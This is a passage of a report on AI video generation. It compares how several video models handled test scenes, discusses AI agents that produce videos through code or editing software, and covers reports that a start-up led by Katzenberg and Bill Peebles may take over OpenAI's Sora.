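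| A man wins the lottery, then sees that his ticket has expired | Seedance 2.5 | Kling distorted his face at the moment of joy; Wan's final bitter smile looked merely resigned |
| A quarrel at a fruit stall, with six reference pictures | Wan 3.0 | Seedance lost a scooter and made a U-shaped magnet round; Kling changed the numbers on the scales |
| Two people dance nine moves in order | Seedance 2.5 | Kling skipped a move; Vidu garbled the lettering on a sign |
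| A woman winds spaghetti on a fork and eats it | no clear winner | Vidu's pasta wound itself up between one moment and the next |
| Five steel balls swing and collide in a Newton's cradle | Kling 4.0 | Vidu's balls overlapped and flew about after five seconds; Wan's moved wrongly from the start |
| A lighter moves around a face in the dark | Seedance 2.5 | Kling's shadows lagged a second behind the flame |

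All four models can make a convincing face or street, but they still lose track of objects and break the laws of physics when a prompt requires an exact result. Wan 3.0 was the best at copying supplied objects and one of the worst at collisions, so it might suit a shop that wants its product shown accurately better than a maker of action scenes.

The test is weak evidence for ranking the models. Six scenes had a clear winner, and Seedance won four of them. If the four models were equally good, one of them would win at least four by luck about 15 percent of the time. 魏 both made and judged the clips, so the judging wasn't blind. 魏 also describes only one result per model for each scene, which can't show how often a model succeeds.

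The test therefore gives no reliable cost per usable clip. 魏 complains of spending 100 yuan (about $15) on just a few videos, which is believable because 100 yuan buys four or five 15-second clips from Seedance 2.5 at API prices.

### Videos made by general AI agents

Video generators also gained competition from general AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which can make a promotional or explanatory video by writing a program instead of generating footage. The user describes the video, and the agent writes a script and then code that positions each title, chart and picture and times its movement. The computer runs the code to draw the frames, and the agent adds narration and music.

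胡 reports that someone made a promotional video for a start-up in this way for $2. That buys 40 seconds of video from Veo 3.1 Lite or 29 seconds from Omni 1.2 Flash, if no attempts fail. A collection of examples on GitHub, the code-sharing site, had more than 400 entries by early November.

The videos are attractive mainly because they are easy to change. If a price in an advertisement is wrong, the agent corrects one line of code and redraws the frames, and everything else stays the same. A video generator would have to remake or edit the whole clip, and might change the presenter's face as well. Code also spells words correctly, which Vidu Q4 Preview failed to do on the sign in 魏's dance scene.

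Other agents operate the software that human editors use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work in Blender and Unreal Engine, two programs for making 3D scenes. Nate Herk, a video maker, gave it a single open-ended instruction to produce a YouTube video about the model's release. It researched the subject, wrote the script, generated narration in a cloned voice, added an AI presenter and edited the video with music and sound effects.

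These examples come from enthusiasts, who tend to publish what worked. In VibeVideoBench's test of video made by code, models failed to deliver so often that the failures changed the ranking. Code is also a poor way to show a realistic person walking down a street. For now, agents mostly compete for work that needs diagrams, text and animated graphics, which video generators never did well. Shops and advertisers buy a lot of that kind of video.

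Agents can also be customers for video models. An agent can write the script and draw the titles itself, and buy only the few shots that need real-looking people. On October 27 Google released a test version of a command-line tool that lets coding agents request media from its models, much as PixVerse had done in March. MiniMax and ByteDance have gone further and built their own agents. MiniMax Design, for example, divides a request among several agents, which take it from script to finished video.

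胡 argues that this is where companies will now compete, because a studio can easily replace a model but not the software in which it plans, edits and stores its work. The argument is plausible, and it would explain why ByteDance puts so much effort into editing apps. But it applies less to developers who buy clips through an API, since resellers already let them switch models easily.

### Reports that Sora may return

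OpenAI has confirmed only that Sora is closed, in a notice on its launch page for Sora 2.

In September, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Katzenberg, a co-founder of the film studio DreamWorks, was starting an AI video company with Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora, and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. They planned to train their own models and sell to filmmakers, and were talking to investors.

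A month later The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to let the new company take over Sora. According to 智东西's October 13 summary of the report, *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the start-up would adapt the model and sell software or services based on it, and OpenAI would receive shares. Neither company had commented. In early November, 胡 still described the takeover as a plan.

So the reports concern a professional tool from another company, not the return of OpenAI's app. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get Sora's weights. With the weights, the start-up could run the model on its own chips, and OpenAI could profit from Sora without using the computing power it closed Sora to save. Otherwise, OpenAI would probably have to keep running the model itself.

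Hollywood has money for such tools. 胡 notes that Netflix paid $587 million for InterPositive, which makes AI software for film production. But Sora had fallen behind its rivals by the time it closed, and those rivals have since released at least one new generation of models. Peebles and his partners would have to improve it a lot to give filmmakers a reason to choose it over Seedance 2.5 or Kling 4.0.
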